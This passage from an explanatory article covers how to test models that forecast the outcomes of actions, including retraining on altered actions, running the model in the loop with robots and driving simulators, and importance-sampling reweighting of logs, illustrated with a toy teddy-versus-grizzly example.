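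Xu and colleagues then trained the model further on altered actions and their real outcomes. Afterward, it rated 30% of the failures as successes, and the area rose to 0.743. But it wrongly forecast failure for 38% of the successes, up from 31%, and the robot it controlled completed slightly fewer tasks (94.8%, compared with 98.4% for the released model). Training on ordinary failures improved it much less than training on altered versions of successful runs, even with the same number of failures. On another set of tasks, the models rated only 2.5% of failures as successes because they rated nearly everything as a failure.

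This check requires someone to carry out the unusual actions, preferably from the same starting point as the usual ones. Returning to that point is easy in a simulator and sometimes possible with a robot arm, but a patient or an economy can't go back to the start.

### Running the model in the loop

The test closest to the intended use is to let the model choose actions and measure the payoff they achieve. This exposes copying, self-generated evidence and plans that rest on lucky outcomes, because the results then depend on the model's own choices. The record should include both the forecast payoff and the achieved payoff. In the forest experiment, the uncorrected model forecast a payoff above 0.6 but achieved one below 0.6, a gap that neither number would have shown alone.

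A good result in the loop doesn't validate all of the model's forecasts. The robot that completed 98.4% of its tasks relied on the same model that rated most failing actions as successes. Its policy seldom proposed an action that would fail, so the robot seldom used the wrong forecasts. Those errors would matter if someone used the model to compare new policies.

Running the model in the real world can be slow and dangerous, but a simulator introduces its own errors. In the driving benchmark, replaying the human driver's recorded path reached the destination 99.8% of the time when the other vehicles also followed their recorded paths. When the other vehicles followed a standard driving rule instead, the same replay collided in 17.6% of cases, so some of the collisions counted against the software probably come from the simulator. The controller also affects the results. The imitator's completion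 rate was 51% with a controller that smoothed its path and 15% without one.

### Reweighting the log

If nobody can take new actions, the log itself can sometimes give the answer. Reweighting, or importance sampling, makes each logged case count in proportion to how much more likely its action is under the new policy than it was under the old one:

weight = P(action | new policy) / P(action | old policy).

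To value the plan of hugging every bear, a hugged teddy gets a weight of 1/0.9 = 1.11, a hugged grizzly gets 1/0.1 = 10, and a visit without a hug gets 0. The weighted average payoff over all visits is

0.45 × 1.11 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 × (−0.5) = 0.25.

A log can be used to test the forecast even if it omits the hidden state, provided it records how likely each decision-maker was to take the action. Software can save that probability when it acts.

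The estimate depends heavily on a few cases with large weights, so it needs about three times as many visits to be as precise as an experiment in which everyone hugs. If past visitors had made the right choice 99% of the time, it would need about 23 times as many. If they had never made a mistake, the log would contain no hugged grizzlies, and the formula would give 0.5 with no sign that half of the cases were missing. The weights multiply over long sequences. For ten independent encounters and visitors who are right 90% of the time, the effective sample size for always hugging shrinks by a factor of about 28 million. Rezende and colleagues note that reweighting also requires refitting the model for every new policy, which their backdoor correction avoids.

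Both methods need a record of what the choices were based on, or at least of the probability of each choice. In ordinary repair work, mechanics choose the machines, and the logs probably contain neither.
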